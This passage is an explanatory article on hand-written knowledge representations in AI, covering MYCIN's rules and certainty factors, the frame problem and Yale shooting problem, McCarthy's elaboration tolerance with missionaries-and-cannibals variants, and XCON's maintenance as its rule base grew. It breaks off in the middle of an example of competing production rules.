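# How well hand-engineered knowledge representations hold up when AI systems grow or change context

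## What is a hand-engineered knowledge representation, and what can go wrong with it?

A hand-engineered knowledge representation is knowledge that people write explicitly into a computer program, as rules, logical statements, categories or links, so that the program can draw conclusions from it. The usual alternative today is to let a program learn from data, but writing the knowledge down came first. Early research in artificial intelligence relied on logic, and in the 1980s companies spent heavily on "expert systems", programs that held specialists' knowledge of a narrow field. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites typical estimates of about $1 billion for 1985 alone. The boom ended when users found expert systems brittle, expensive to build and maintain, and hard to adapt. Even so, database products absorbed rule processing, hospitals still use hand-written rules to warn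 doctors about prescriptions, and web search companies keep large stores of explicit facts.

It is still unclear how much of the trouble came from the representations themselves. A relation that an expert wrote down was presumably right, or close enough, for the cases the expert had in mind. That relation may no longer hold when the program becomes many times larger, or when somebody uses it in another hospital, in another decade or for another task.

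### The main forms

Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, describe a representation as a surrogate inside the program for something outside it. A program that plans how to assemble a bicycle, for example, uses symbols for the wheels and chain. Because any surrogate leaves something out, they conclude that a program that reasons long and broadly enough about the natural world will eventually reach false conclusions, even if its logic is sound. Mathematical objects are an exception because a computer can represent them exactly. The argument applies equally to learned and hand-written representations, so the existence of errors doesn't count against either kind. It is more useful to know where the errors come from and whether anyone notices them.

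A production rule is an if-then rule. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, divides it into a pattern and an action. The program compares the pattern with its stored facts and, if they match, carries out the action.

A logical axiom is a general statement in a formal language, with no instruction about when to use it. McCarthy's *Common Sense Knowledge*, a part of the same lecture, gives the example that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain a noise or a silence. A production rule, by contrast, contains the fact only as part of one procedure. Axioms can also be combined, and Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* gives an example from Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense. From "people love their children" and "seeing someone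 you love makes you smile", a program can derive that seeing your child would make you smile.

In computing, an ontology is the set of things, categories and relations that a system can represent. Gruber (2008), in *Ontology (Definition)*, lists its usual contents as classes, attributes and relationships, and constraints on how to use them consistently. An ontology's omissions matter as much as its contents. The medical program MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics, had an ontology of bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. McCarthy points out that it did not include doctors, hospitals, illness or death.

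*Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines a knowledge graph as a network of facts whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them. A single edge can store the fact "Santiago is the capital of Chile", but a general statement such as "All capitals are cities" needs a rule or an ontology on top of the graph. A program can then combine the two to deduce that Santiago is a city. Volunteers built Wikidata, but software extracted much of DBpedia from Wikipedia, so not all knowledge graphs are hand-made.

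### One medical rule, step by step

MYCIN had two main parts. The knowledge base was the store of rules and facts about infections, and the inference engine was the program that derived conclusions from them. The rules numbered 200 in the original system and almost 500 by 1978. One of them, which Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, works through, reads in plain English:

*If the organism is gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it is aerobic, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.*

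Gram-negative is a result of a standard staining test, aerobic means the organism grows in the presence of oxygen, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). The expert who supplied the rule chose this value by judgement.

The engine normally worked backwards. It started from a goal, here the class of the organism, and collected the rules whose conclusions bore on that goal. For each condition in a rule it then looked for a stored value, tried to derive one from other rules, or put a question to the physician. Suppose the record for this organism now holds gram-negative at 1.0, rod-shaped at 0.8 and aerobic at 0.6. The match runs as follows:

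1. The engine compares the first condition with the record, finds gram-negative at 1.0, and sets a running tally to 1.0.
2. It finds rod-shaped at 0.8. The tally always keeps the lowest value so far, so it drops to 0.8.
3. It finds aerobic at 0.6, and the tally drops to 0.6.
4. Every condition has cleared the threshold of 0.2, so the rule fires. The engine multiplies the tally by the rule's own certainty factor:

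 0.8 × min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) = 0.48

The engine adds "Enterobacteriaceae, 0.48" to the patient's record, where other rules can use it. If another rule points to the same family, a further formula combines the two pieces of evidence.

Small changes in the input alter the outcome. If the certainty for "aerobic" had been 0.2 or less, the engine would have treated the condition as false and rejected the rule. If the physician had typed UNKNOWN and no other rule had filled the gap, the engine would have ignored the rule. The engine compares symbols and multiplies numbers, so it would process a rule about carburettors in the same way as one about bacteria. The people who write the rules and type the answers have to connect the symbol for "rod" to a rod under a microscope (the problem of grounding).

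A neural network, by contrast, holds knowledge in the weighted connections between layers of simple units. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the examples. A network trained on laboratory records might well learn to associate gram-negative aerobic rods with the Enterobacteriaceae, but nobody would have written that association, and no single line in the network would contain it. Large language models acquire their knowledge this way from enormous quantities of text. Senator describes that knowledge as extensive and easy to access, but uncurated and spread over so many weights that people can hardly examine it.

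### Why people wrote knowledge by hand

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a history of the project by MYCIN's builders, reports that before using rules they tried a semantic network, a web of linked concepts modelled on a program that answered questions about South American geography. They had trouble fitting the loosely structured knowledge of infectious disease into it. It also reports that the project's two medical experts, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, found rules easier to understand because a chain of rules gave them a line of reasoning they could criticise. With a working prototype, they could quickly see what their rules led to and trace a bad result back to a particular rule.

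The system was also easy to correct. When somebody added a rule, the system automatically listed it under the attribute its conclusion was about, so nobody had to work out how it connected to all the others. A physician could type WHY during a consultation to get an explanation of the question on the screen.

Hand-written rules also needed little data. The 0.8 in the example came from a specialist's experience rather than thousands of labelled cases. Explicit structure can still reduce the data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher whose work Scientific American describes, built a system that answers questions such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. According to Mao, a pure neural network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on that task, while a network combined with symbolic reasoning needs a tenth as many. This evidence covers one well-defined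 kind of reasoning about scenes, so it hardly supports writing everything down.

A doctor who inspects a rule can see what it states and compare it with what she knows, but she cannot tell from its text whether the world has changed since someone wrote it.

### Brittleness

McCarthy gave the standard account of the weakness in 1984. He called expert systems "brittle", meaning they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers originally intended and usually did not recognise their own limitations.

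MYCIN's representation of patients shows how hard such a system can be to extend. The program asked many questions about the patient being treated, but its variables could not range over patients, and it never compared two people's infections. McCarthy concluded that it would be hard to modify MYCIN to learn from its experience. Adding a few rules about bacteria would not help, because the program's vocabulary could not express the comparison.

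A program's failure to recognise its limits is a separate defect from being hard to extend, and probably the more dangerous one. A program that is only hard to extend could still decline a case and send the physician elsewhere. When told of cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else, though the patient would probably die of the disease before the drug worked. Senator uses "brittleness" more loosely, for results that become unreliable at or beyond the boundary of a system's knowledge. That usage covers both defects, which are worth distinguishing because fixing one might not fix the other.

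Used as intended, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as specialists. McCarthy wrote that it did reasonably well without common sense, provided that the user had some and understood the program's limits. Brittleness therefore depends partly on the user, because a physician who knows that cholera patients need fluids can supply what the rules leave out.

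### Growth and change of context

A representation can run into problems when the system grows or its context changes. Growth means adding rules, authors, uses or computing power, as when MYCIN expanded from 200 rules to almost 500. A change of context means using the same representation in a different place, at a different time, for a different task or alongside different systems.

Davis and colleagues use an example from electronics to show how a representation selects what its users see. Engineers commonly treat a circuit as a set of components joined by connections along which signals travel instantly. This works very well for many purposes. But the same representation, with no symbols changed, is wrong for studying the electrodynamics inside a device, where signals take time to travel.

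Hospitals have the same problem with alerts, the rule-based warnings in electronic patient records. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists changes in clinical recommendations, workflows, software releases and institutional policy among the causes of malfunction. Any of these can happen without anyone changing the rule itself. A knowledge base can therefore go wrong without growing, and it can also grow a great deal while its setting stays the same. In practice, growth and changes of context often occur together, because people add rules in order to use a system in a new setting, and it is then hard to tell which one caused a failure.

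### Four kinds of failure

"The system broke" can mean at least four things.

- A needed fact is missing. Scientists came to understand the *Legionella* bacteria only after the Stanford team had finished MYCIN, and the program's reply to new bacteria was "unrecognized response".
- A stated relation is false in the new setting. One MYCIN rule ranks clindamycin joint first, at 0.99, against *Bacteroides*, a group of gut bacteria that has since become much more resistant to the drug.
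- A rule silently stops firing. If a laboratory no longer reported whether organisms were aerobic, the engine would pass over the Enterobacteriaceae rule and carry on.
- A symbol no longer refers to what its author meant. "Varenicline" on a hospital's list meant a drug that helps people to stop smoking, until a nasal spray for dry eyes with the same ingredient joined the list.

*Recent Trends in Antimicrobial Resistance among Anaerobic Clinical Isolates* (2023) reports that clindamycin resistance in *Bacteroides* and its relative *Parabacteroides* was under 10% in Europe, the United States and Canada in the 1990s, and 35% some twenty years later. These figures cannot be compared directly with a certainty factor of 0.99, which is not a cure rate. But a near-certain recommendation of clindamycin is hard to defend when a third of the strains resist it.

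The meaning of "bacteroides" in that rule has changed too. Microbiologists proposed splitting several species off as *Prevotella* in 1990, according to *The redefined identity of Prevotella* (2026). They moved others to *Parabacteroides* in 2006 and to *Phocaeicola* in 2021, according to *Lessons from the model gut Bacteroidales Bacteroides fragilis and Bacteroides thetaiotaomicron* (2025). Anyone updating the rule would have to check both whether the drug still works and which organisms the name now covers.

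Of the four examples, only the missing bacterium produces a message that tells the user something is wrong. The others produce a normal-looking recommendation or no output at all, and one failure can cause another. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes the varenicline case, in which an alert was supposed to appear for smokers who were not taking any drug to help them quit. The alert relied on a list that identified those drugs by ingredient, regardless of how patients take them. After US regulators approved the nasal spray in 2021, the hospital's software automatically added it to the list. The alert then stopped appearing for smokers using the spray for dry eyes, because they were counted as already in treatment. A member of Wright's team discovered the mistake after happening to see a Facebook advertisement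 for the spray and checking the list.

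## Why does a rule that holds in one situation fail in a slightly different one?

To keep working, the varenicline alert would have needed an exception for a nasal spray that did not yet exist. AI researchers had met the same difficulty decades earlier, when they tried to describe the results of actions in logic. Their examples involve toy blocks, a teacup, a gun and a rowing boat, and are simple enough to show exactly which assumption fails.

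Most of these examples use the situation calculus, a notation McCarthy introduced. A situation is a history of actions. S₀ is the starting point, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. A fluent is a property that can change between situations, such as the colour of a block. An effect axiom is a formula that describes what an action changes.

### Preconditions, non-effects and side effects

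The qualification problem is that no list of an action's preconditions is ever complete. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, gives the example of a robot that moves blocks:

possible(moveToTable(x), s) → clear(x, s) ∧ ¬onTable(x, s)

In words, if the robot can move block x to the table, then nothing is on top of x and x is not already on the table. A program can use this formula to rule moves out. But to plan, it must conclude that a move *is* possible, which requires the reverse implication. That implication is false if somebody has glued the block down or the robot's battery is flat. Soutchanski ignores such "minor" qualifications and assumes that the axiom lists every precondition.

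Adding more preconditions doesn't help much, because each one deals with a single objection and leaves the rest open. McCarthy (1980) argued this in *Missionaries and Cannibals* with a story about a dunce who is given a puzzle about crossing a river in a rowing boat. He proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. If you exclude bridges, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When you give up and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

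The frame problem concerns what an action leaves alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two effect axioms:

Colour(x, c, do(paint(x, c), s))

Position(x, p, do(move(x, p), s))

Suppose a program has one axiom that painting an object a colour makes it that colour, and another that moving an object to a place puts it there. Object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anybody would expect A to be blue and in the garden, but the program can deduce only that it is in the garden, because the axioms don't rule out that the move changed its colour. The obvious repair is to add frame axioms, which state what an action leaves unchanged: moving an object doesn't change its colour, and painting it doesn't change its position.

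The number of frame axioms grows quickly. With A actions and F fluents, Soutchanski puts the worst case at about 2 × A × F, because each pair of action and fluent may need one axiom for when the fluent stays true and another for when it stays false. Ten actions and ten fluents give about 200 axioms, and a hundred of each give about 20,000. Adding a single fluent to the larger system could require 200 more. Frame axioms also have exceptions. The axiom that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, for example, fails when the object goes into a pot of paint.

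Indirect effects cause the ramification problem. The encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard with a spoon resting in the cup. Two formulas describe the case:

Position(x, p, do(move(x, p), s))

In(y, x, s) ∧ Position(x, p, s) → Position(y, p, s)

Moving a cup out of a cupboard also moves a spoon inside the cup, although the effect axiom for moving the cup does not cover the spoon. A frame axiom stating that moving one object leaves all the others in place would be false here, and a program that relied on it would conclude that the spoon was still in the cupboard.

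Indirect effects can also form chains. *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation* (Gustafsson and Kvarnström, 2004) describes a hunter who loads a gun and then fires it. Loading makes a noise, a turkey that can hear the noise hides, and a hiding turkey survives the shot. Loading the gun therefore saves the turkey unless it is deaf, even though the definition of loading contains nothing about turkeys.

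### Assuming that things are normal

People cope with open-ended exceptions by assuming that things are normal until they learn otherwise. Lee (2005), in *Automated Reasoning about Actions*, gives the example of someone who hears that there is a car in a garage and concludes that they could drive it. They drop that conclusion when they learn that there is no petrol, return to it when they learn that the car is electric and charged, and drop it again when they learn that it is a toy.

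Classical logic cannot reproduce this pattern because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. Nonmonotonic reasoning lets a system withdraw an earlier conclusion when it learns a new fact. The fallback statement, here that a car is drivable, is called a default.

McCarthy's method for reasoning with defaults is circumscription, which amounts to assuming as little abnormality as possible. McCarthy's *Common Sense Reasoning* (1984) illustrates the idea with birds. With a predicate Ab for "abnormal", the knowledge looks like this:

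Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Flies(x)

Penguin(x) → Ab(x)

A model is a complete way the world could be that fits all the axioms. Circumscription considers only minimal models, and a conclusion follows if it is true in all of them. A model is minimal if no other model agrees with it about everything else while making only a proper subset of the same things abnormal. If all a program knows about an animal is that it is a bird, no minimal model makes the animal abnormal, so the program concludes that it flies. If the program then learns that the bird is a penguin, it no longer draws that conclusion. Someone can later add a line for ostriches without changing either existing line.

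The same device answers the dunce. The axioms include a rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. Circumscription then yields the conjecture that nothing does, because no known fact requires an obstacle. McCarthy acknowledged that the vocabulary must now include odd entities such as "something wrong with the boat". He also noted that a puzzle, by convention, leaves out nothing relevant, so the solver can treat the result as an inference, while someone at a real river should treat it as a hypothesis.

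Circumscription also seemed to dispose of the frame problem. In place of thousands of frame axioms, McCarthy proposed one general default, which people often call the common sense law of inertia:

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, do(a, s))

A fact that is true before an action stays true afterwards, unless the action is abnormal with respect to that fact in that situation. The author lists the known abnormalities, such as painting, which changes an object's colour, and circumscription rules out any others.

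### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, checked whether this default gives the conclusions its authors intended. They worked at Yale, and their test involved a person, a gun and four axioms:

1. The person is alive in S₀.
2. After any Load action, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, then Shoot is abnormal with respect to being alive, and the person is dead afterwards.
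4. The law of inertia, as above.

Somebody loads the gun, waits for a while and shoots. None of the axioms gives waiting any effect, so the gun ought to stay loaded and the person ought to die. Circumscription does not yield that conclusion, because two different stories are both minimal:

| Situation | Intended story | Unintended story |
|---|---|---|
| S₀, at the start | alive | alive |
| S₁, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
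| S₂, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S₃, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The only abnormality | shooting ends "alive" | waiting ends "loaded" |

Working forwards in time gives the intended story. Loading is normal with respect to being alive, and waiting is normal with respect to the gun being loaded. The gun is therefore still loaded when it is fired, and axiom 3 forces an abnormality.

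The unintended story comes from working backwards. If the shot is normal with respect to being alive, then by axiom 3 the gun was not loaded in S₂. But by axiom 2 it was loaded in S₁, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, which is an abnormality.

Every model contains at least one abnormality. Each story contains exactly one, and neither abnormality is a subset of the other, so we can conclude only that the person is either alive or dead at the end.

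None of the four axioms is false, and an expert who reviewed them one at a time would probably accept each one. The problem arises when a sensible default applies to two facts and can preserve either one only by giving up the other. Hanks and McDermott reproduced the result in two other nonmonotonic logics, Raymond Reiter's default logic and McDermott's own, and with a different notation for time, so the fault was not specific to one formalism.

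They traced the failure to the meaning of "minimal". Circumscription compares sets of abnormalities without regard to when each one happens, but in the intended story they happen as late as possible. Yoav Shoham built a logic around that criterion, which he called chronological minimality. Vladimir Lifschitz devised a version of circumscription that lets the person writing the rules specify that earlier abnormalities count for more.

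Both repairs give the right answer for the gun, but Hanks and McDermott objected that they lost what had made circumscription attractive. It had promised a simple, general addition to logic that would pick out the sensible conclusions in any subject. With the repairs, someone first had to work out the right conclusions for each kind of problem and then choose a criterion that produced them. Hanks and McDermott added that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. A criterion suited to a short wait might therefore be wrong for a long one.

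So many other proposals followed that Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, wondered what another could add. They then offered one in which a situation's abnormality does not depend on how the situation came about.

### Reiter's successor state axioms

Reiter's solution makes the assumption of normality once, while the author is writing the axioms, and afterwards needs only classical logic. Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, demonstrate it with the fluent Broken. Their effect axioms are that dropping a fragile object breaks it, that a bomb exploding next to an object breaks it, and that repairing an object makes it unbroken. The author then assumes that nothing else can break or mend anything. With that assumption, all the axioms about Broken collapse into one. Slightly simplified, it reads:

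Broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔
(a = drop(x) ∧ Fragile(x))
∨ ∃b (a = explode(b) ∧ NextTo(b, x, s))
∨ (Broken(x, s) ∧ a ≠ repair(x))

An object is broken after action a if and only if a has just broken it, or it was broken already and a was not a repair. This is a successor state axiom, and it has the same general form for any fluent F:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺ ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻)

Here γ⁺ covers every condition under which an action makes F true, and γ⁻ covers every condition under which an action makes F false. The frame axioms are now implicit. Talking on the phone does not drop, explode or repair anything, so it follows that it does not break anything.

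A system with F fluents and A actions needs one successor state axiom per fluent and one precondition axiom per action, or F + A in total. It also needs a routine set of axioms stating that actions with different names are different. For 100 actions and 100 fluents, Soutchanski's formulas give 200 axioms instead of 20,000. The axioms also stay short if few actions affect any one fluent, which is usually true.

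The method handles the Yale story easily. Hanks and McDermott's effect axioms become:

Loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = Load ∨ Loaded(s)

Alive(do(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = Shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

The gun is loaded after the Load action. The axiom includes no way for the gun to become unloaded, so it is still loaded after the wait, and the person dies.

How far this solves the frame problem depends on the subject matter. Soutchanski writes that Reiter's approach solves it "sometimes", meaning for simple, deterministic actions that happen one at a time and have no duration. Tossing a coin does not fit the required form, because its effect is heads *or* tails. Brachman and Levesque's basic version also does not allow for events that other agents cause without the program's knowledge. And whoever writes the axioms must find every indirect effect in advance and write it in as a direct one, which Soutchanski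 calls a strong assumption. For the teacup, they must include in the axiom for Position the fact that moving a container moves its contents.

Other formalisms relax some of these limits. For instance, the logic that Gustafsson and Kvarnström use can represent actions with duration, concurrent actions and chains of side effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical frame problem is more or less solved, which seems fair if the problem is how to state briefly what an action leaves unchanged.

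The assumption of completeness can still be false, though. Suppose people start unloading guns. Once somebody adds an effect axiom for Unload, software can regenerate the successor state axiom with the new exception, so the author never has to edit the long formula by hand. But until then, the program will deduce that an unloaded gun is loaded, with no sign that anything is wrong, whereas circumscription treated that conclusion as a conjecture.

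Even the idea that most actions leave most things unchanged depends on the vocabulary chosen by whoever writes the knowledge base. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this by defining a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge off then changes a property of every particle in the universe. Nobody would put fridgeons in a knowledge base, but the law of inertia doesn't exclude them, so the writer has to choose good categories first. Solving the technical frame problem also doesn't explain how a program could tell which facts are relevant to its task, a question that Hubert Dreyfus pressed.

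### Missionaries, cannibals and elaboration tolerance

In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) proposed a way to measure how well a representation copes with change. Elaboration tolerance is how easily people can modify a set of facts to take in new circumstances. In the best case, they only have to add a sentence. In his 1984 lecture, McCarthy had called the usual way of changing programs "education by brain surgery", because the person making the change has to know exactly how the program works inside.

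His test case was an old puzzle about how three missionaries and three cannibals can all cross a river in a boat that holds two people. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat them.

The computer scientist Saul Amarel represented each state of the puzzle by three digits, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. One solution takes eleven crossings:

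331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000

In the first crossing, two cannibals row over, leaving three missionaries, one cannibal and no boat on the starting bank. One cannibal then brings the boat back, giving 321 (three missionaries, two cannibals and one boat), and so on.

The rules of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle take only a few lines. If m missionaries and c cannibals are on the starting bank, then 3 − m and 3 − c are on the other. A bank is safe if it has no missionaries or at least as many missionaries as cannibals. The boat can carry one or two people. There are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, few enough to search by hand.

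This is an excellent representation for the puzzle as stated. But McCarthy points out that its formulas contain no facts about rivers, boats or people. Amarel did the common-sense reasoning himself when he chose the digits. For example, writing 3 − m for the number of missionaries on the far bank assumes that none appear or vanish on the way.

McCarthy compared Amarel's digits with a version in the situation calculus, in which named people form groups and groups cross the river. Its main rule, put partly into words, is:

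¬Ab(group, b₁, b₂, s) → after the group crosses from b₁ to b₂, the people at b₁ are those who were there before, minus the group

A matching formula adds the group to the people at b₂. A separate rule sets the capacity of the boat:

Crossable(group, b₁, b₂, s) → 0 < size of group < 3

Suppose there is one oar on each bank. One person can row with a single oar, but a boat with two people needs both. The puzzle is still solvable because a cannibal can row over alone and bring back the second oar, after which the original solution works.

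Amarel's three digits have no place for the oars. Someone would have to extend every state with at least one more number and rewrite the definition of a move. In the situation calculus, McCarthy could express the new requirement by adding a sentence:

size of group > number of oars in the boat → Ab(group, b₁, b₂, s)

McCarthy also adds an action for putting an oar in the boat and facts about where the oars start. No existing formula has to change, because the crossing rule already has a condition, ¬Ab, that allows for new exceptions. He still found the result rather ad hoc. Adding a sentence that raises the boat's limit to three people would not be enough to enlarge it.

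The missionaries and cannibals puzzle has no solution when there are four of each instead of three. In English, one added sentence is enough to make this change. But if a logical representation already contains "there are three missionaries", adding "there are four missionaries" produces a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows, so somebody has to find the old number and replace it.

In Amarel's version, that means starting from 441, allowing digits up to 4, and writing 4 − m for the far bank. The edits are small, but whoever makes them has to understand the formulas. The capacity rule in the situation calculus also contains a 3, which must stay because it limits the boat's load and doesn't depend on the number of missionaries.

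The difficulty is worse because two knowledge bases can agree on every conclusion today and still disagree after the same update. McCarthy credits Tom Costello with an example in which the text gives the boat's capacity as one less than the number of missionaries, instead of as two. With three missionaries, the two wordings have exactly the same logical consequences. When the number changes to four, however, the boat in Costello's version holds three and the puzzle is solvable. Testing the two versions on present cases would not reveal this difference.

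Four missionaries and four cannibals can all cross the river if one of the missionaries is Jesus, because he can walk on water beside a full boat. Amarel's digits count the missionaries without distinguishing between them, so this change requires a separate digit for Jesus and new rules for moving him.

McCarthy tried two ways of making the change in the situation calculus. He could rewrite the capacity rule so that it does not count Jesus:

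Crossable(group, b₁, b₂, s) → 0 < size of (group without Jesus) < 3

This works, but it is brain surgery, since the editor has to know the exact form of the old rule. His alternative was to add a sentence:

Crossable(group, b₁, b₂, s) → Crossable(group ∪ {Jesus}, b₁, b₂, s)

Under the added rule, any group that can cross can also cross with Jesus. McCarthy called this something of a cheat, because it contains nothing about walking on water. The rule has a more serious defect if the original capacity rule stays in force. If two ordinary missionaries can cross, the added rule implies that they can also cross with Jesus, but the capacity rule forbids groups of three. Together, the two rules imply that no two ordinary people can ever cross in the boat. The added rule has the intended effect only if the capacity rule is a default or somebody edits it.

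The oars and the walking missionary turn out differently because the original author allowed for exceptions in the crossing rule, through an Ab condition, but not in the capacity rule. McCarthy made the general point that the changes a formalism tolerates depend on which aspects of the subject it treats nonmonotonically. An author who could foresee where exceptions would arise could prepare for them, but foreseeing them is difficult.

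Some changes require a different vocabulary. In another variant, three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him. If the formal language treats missionaries and cannibals as two fixed types, it cannot express that a person has moved from one to the other. MYCIN had a similar limitation, since its variables could not range over patients.

McCarthy listed about twenty variants and admitted that he did not know how to write a situation calculus formalization that would tolerate all or even most of them. His goal, which he said he had not reached, was a logical language as tolerant as English combined with ordinary background knowledge. He thought representing contexts explicitly should help, an idea that Cyc developed as microtheories. He also suspected that researchers using other methods would face the same problem and might not have noticed it yet.

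### Later attempts

Other researchers took up McCarthy's list of variants. Lifschitz (2000), in *Missionaries and Cannibals in the Causal Calculator*, formalized the puzzle for a program that reasons about actions using a logic that distinguishes what is true from what has a cause. Lee then redesigned the program and its input language. The new language includes causal laws that later information can override, the kind of flexibility McCarthy's capacity rule lacked. Lee used it to formalize five of McCarthy's variants (the fourth pair, a boat for three, the converted cannibal, the walk on water and a bridge), but not the one about the oars.

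Lee also corrected a mistake in McCarthy's original list. McCarthy had written that four pairs could cross with a boat that holds three but five could not, and Lee showed that five can.

Gustafsson and Kvarnström covered all nineteen variants in the version of the list they used. They borrowed their method from object-oriented programming, in which a special kind of object inherits the description of a general kind. For instance, a water tank with a flow through it inherits the whole description of tanks, and an author can override one inherited part without changing the rest. This gives authors a standard place to put exceptions and lets several people work on the same description.

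These attempts show that a careful formalism can handle many more changes than Amarel's digits can. They are weaker evidence about unforeseen changes, because the designers already had McCarthy's list of variants. McCarthy had proposed a set of variants because a programmer who knows the puzzle in advance can tailor a program to it, but a published set has some of the same weakness. In April 2003 he added a twentieth variant, in which a person who has rowed twice is too tired to row again, so a program has to count how many times each person has rowed.

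## What happens as a rule base grows?

McCarthy could change his river-crossing puzzle and check the consequences himself, because the whole representation fits on a page. Commercial rule bases of the 1980s contained thousands of rules, more than any one person could keep in mind. The best-known case is XCON, originally called R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to plan how to assemble the computers it sold.

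### XCON

DEC let customers choose components individually, so most of its systems were one of a kind. For each order, somebody had to add any missing parts and decide where everything would go in the cabinets. DEC had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program to do this. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (not the McDermott of the Yale shooting problem), built a program from production rules instead.

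McDermott (1980), in *R1*, gives an example of what the rules had to cover. Modules plug into backplanes with either four or nine slots, and a box has room for five four-slot backplanes. A nine-slot backplane can usually replace two four-slot ones, but it can't occupy the second and third positions because the modules in a backplane must all draw on the same regulator. One regulator powers the first two positions, and another powers the rest. Nobody had written much of this knowledge down before McDermott interviewed the experts.

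A rule about positions in a box therefore depends on a fact about regulators. If DEC had released a box with one large regulator, the rule would have been needlessly strict for that box, and the rule's text might not have shown why.

The April 1979 prototype of R1, a program that configured computer orders for DEC, had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. Five months later it had about 750. McDermott's *R1: The Formative Years* (1981) records his surprise that special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Six experts then checked the program's output on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC put it into regular use in January 1980.

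At this stage McDermott thought refining and extending the knowledge in such a system was "quite easy". He had written most of it himself, but DEC had to learn it from scratch. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes the handover from inside the company. The engineers who took over maintenance were mostly not AI experts and had never used OPS4, the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

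Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. At that size, about 3,100 rules would change each year, or about a dozen every working day.

A person who changes one rule may have to consider its effect on any of the others. With n rules there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs:

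| Stage | Rules | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, April 1979 | 250 | 31,125 |
| September 1979 | 750 | 280,875 |
| DEC takes over maintenance, about 1981 | 1,000 | 499,500 |
| Polit's account, 1984 | 2,500 | 3,123,750 |
| Soloway and colleagues, 1987 | 6,200 | 19,216,900 |

The number of rules grew about 25-fold and the number of pairs more than 600-fold. Nineteen million is an upper limit on the pairs that could interact, since McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask and most pairs could never do so. If the 6,200 rules had formed 100 equal groups that did not affect one another, only about 190,000 pairs could have interacted. Someone would still have had to make sure the groups were separate.

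McDermott reports that adding rules hardly changed the time per step, which was about 0.15 seconds. At that rate, a typical order of 1,000 steps took two and a half minutes.

XCON continued to give good answers. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university course page, reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy and estimated savings of $25 million a year. The page is a second-hand source, but Soloway and colleagues also call the program's performance satisfactory. They were concerned that XCON was becoming harder to change.

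Growth was only part of the reason, because DEC kept bringing out new products and the facts would have changed even if the rule base had stayed small. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, found that some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed almost as fast. Their engineers couldn't choose when to make updates, because a configurator is of little use if it can't handle a new product on the day it goes on sale. Each of these changes took more work in a larger rule base.

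### Why one change disturbed another

XCON's rules worked on a shared store of facts about the current order. In OPS5, the later version of XCON's language, every rule could match, change or delete any item in that store, as RuleWorks' *Knowledge Representation and Working Memory* explains. A rule could therefore affect another rule without mentioning it, by changing a fact that the other rule tested.

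Rules also competed. When several matched at once, the OPS languages had to pick one, and McDermott relied heavily on their preference for special cases: if one rule matched all the facts that another did and some more besides, it went first. Here is a simplified, made-up example:

1. If a module is waiting and a slot is free, put the module in the slot.
2. If a module is waiting, a slot is free and the module is a multiplexer, check the panel space.
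3. If a module is waiting, a slot is free and the box is short of power, add another box.

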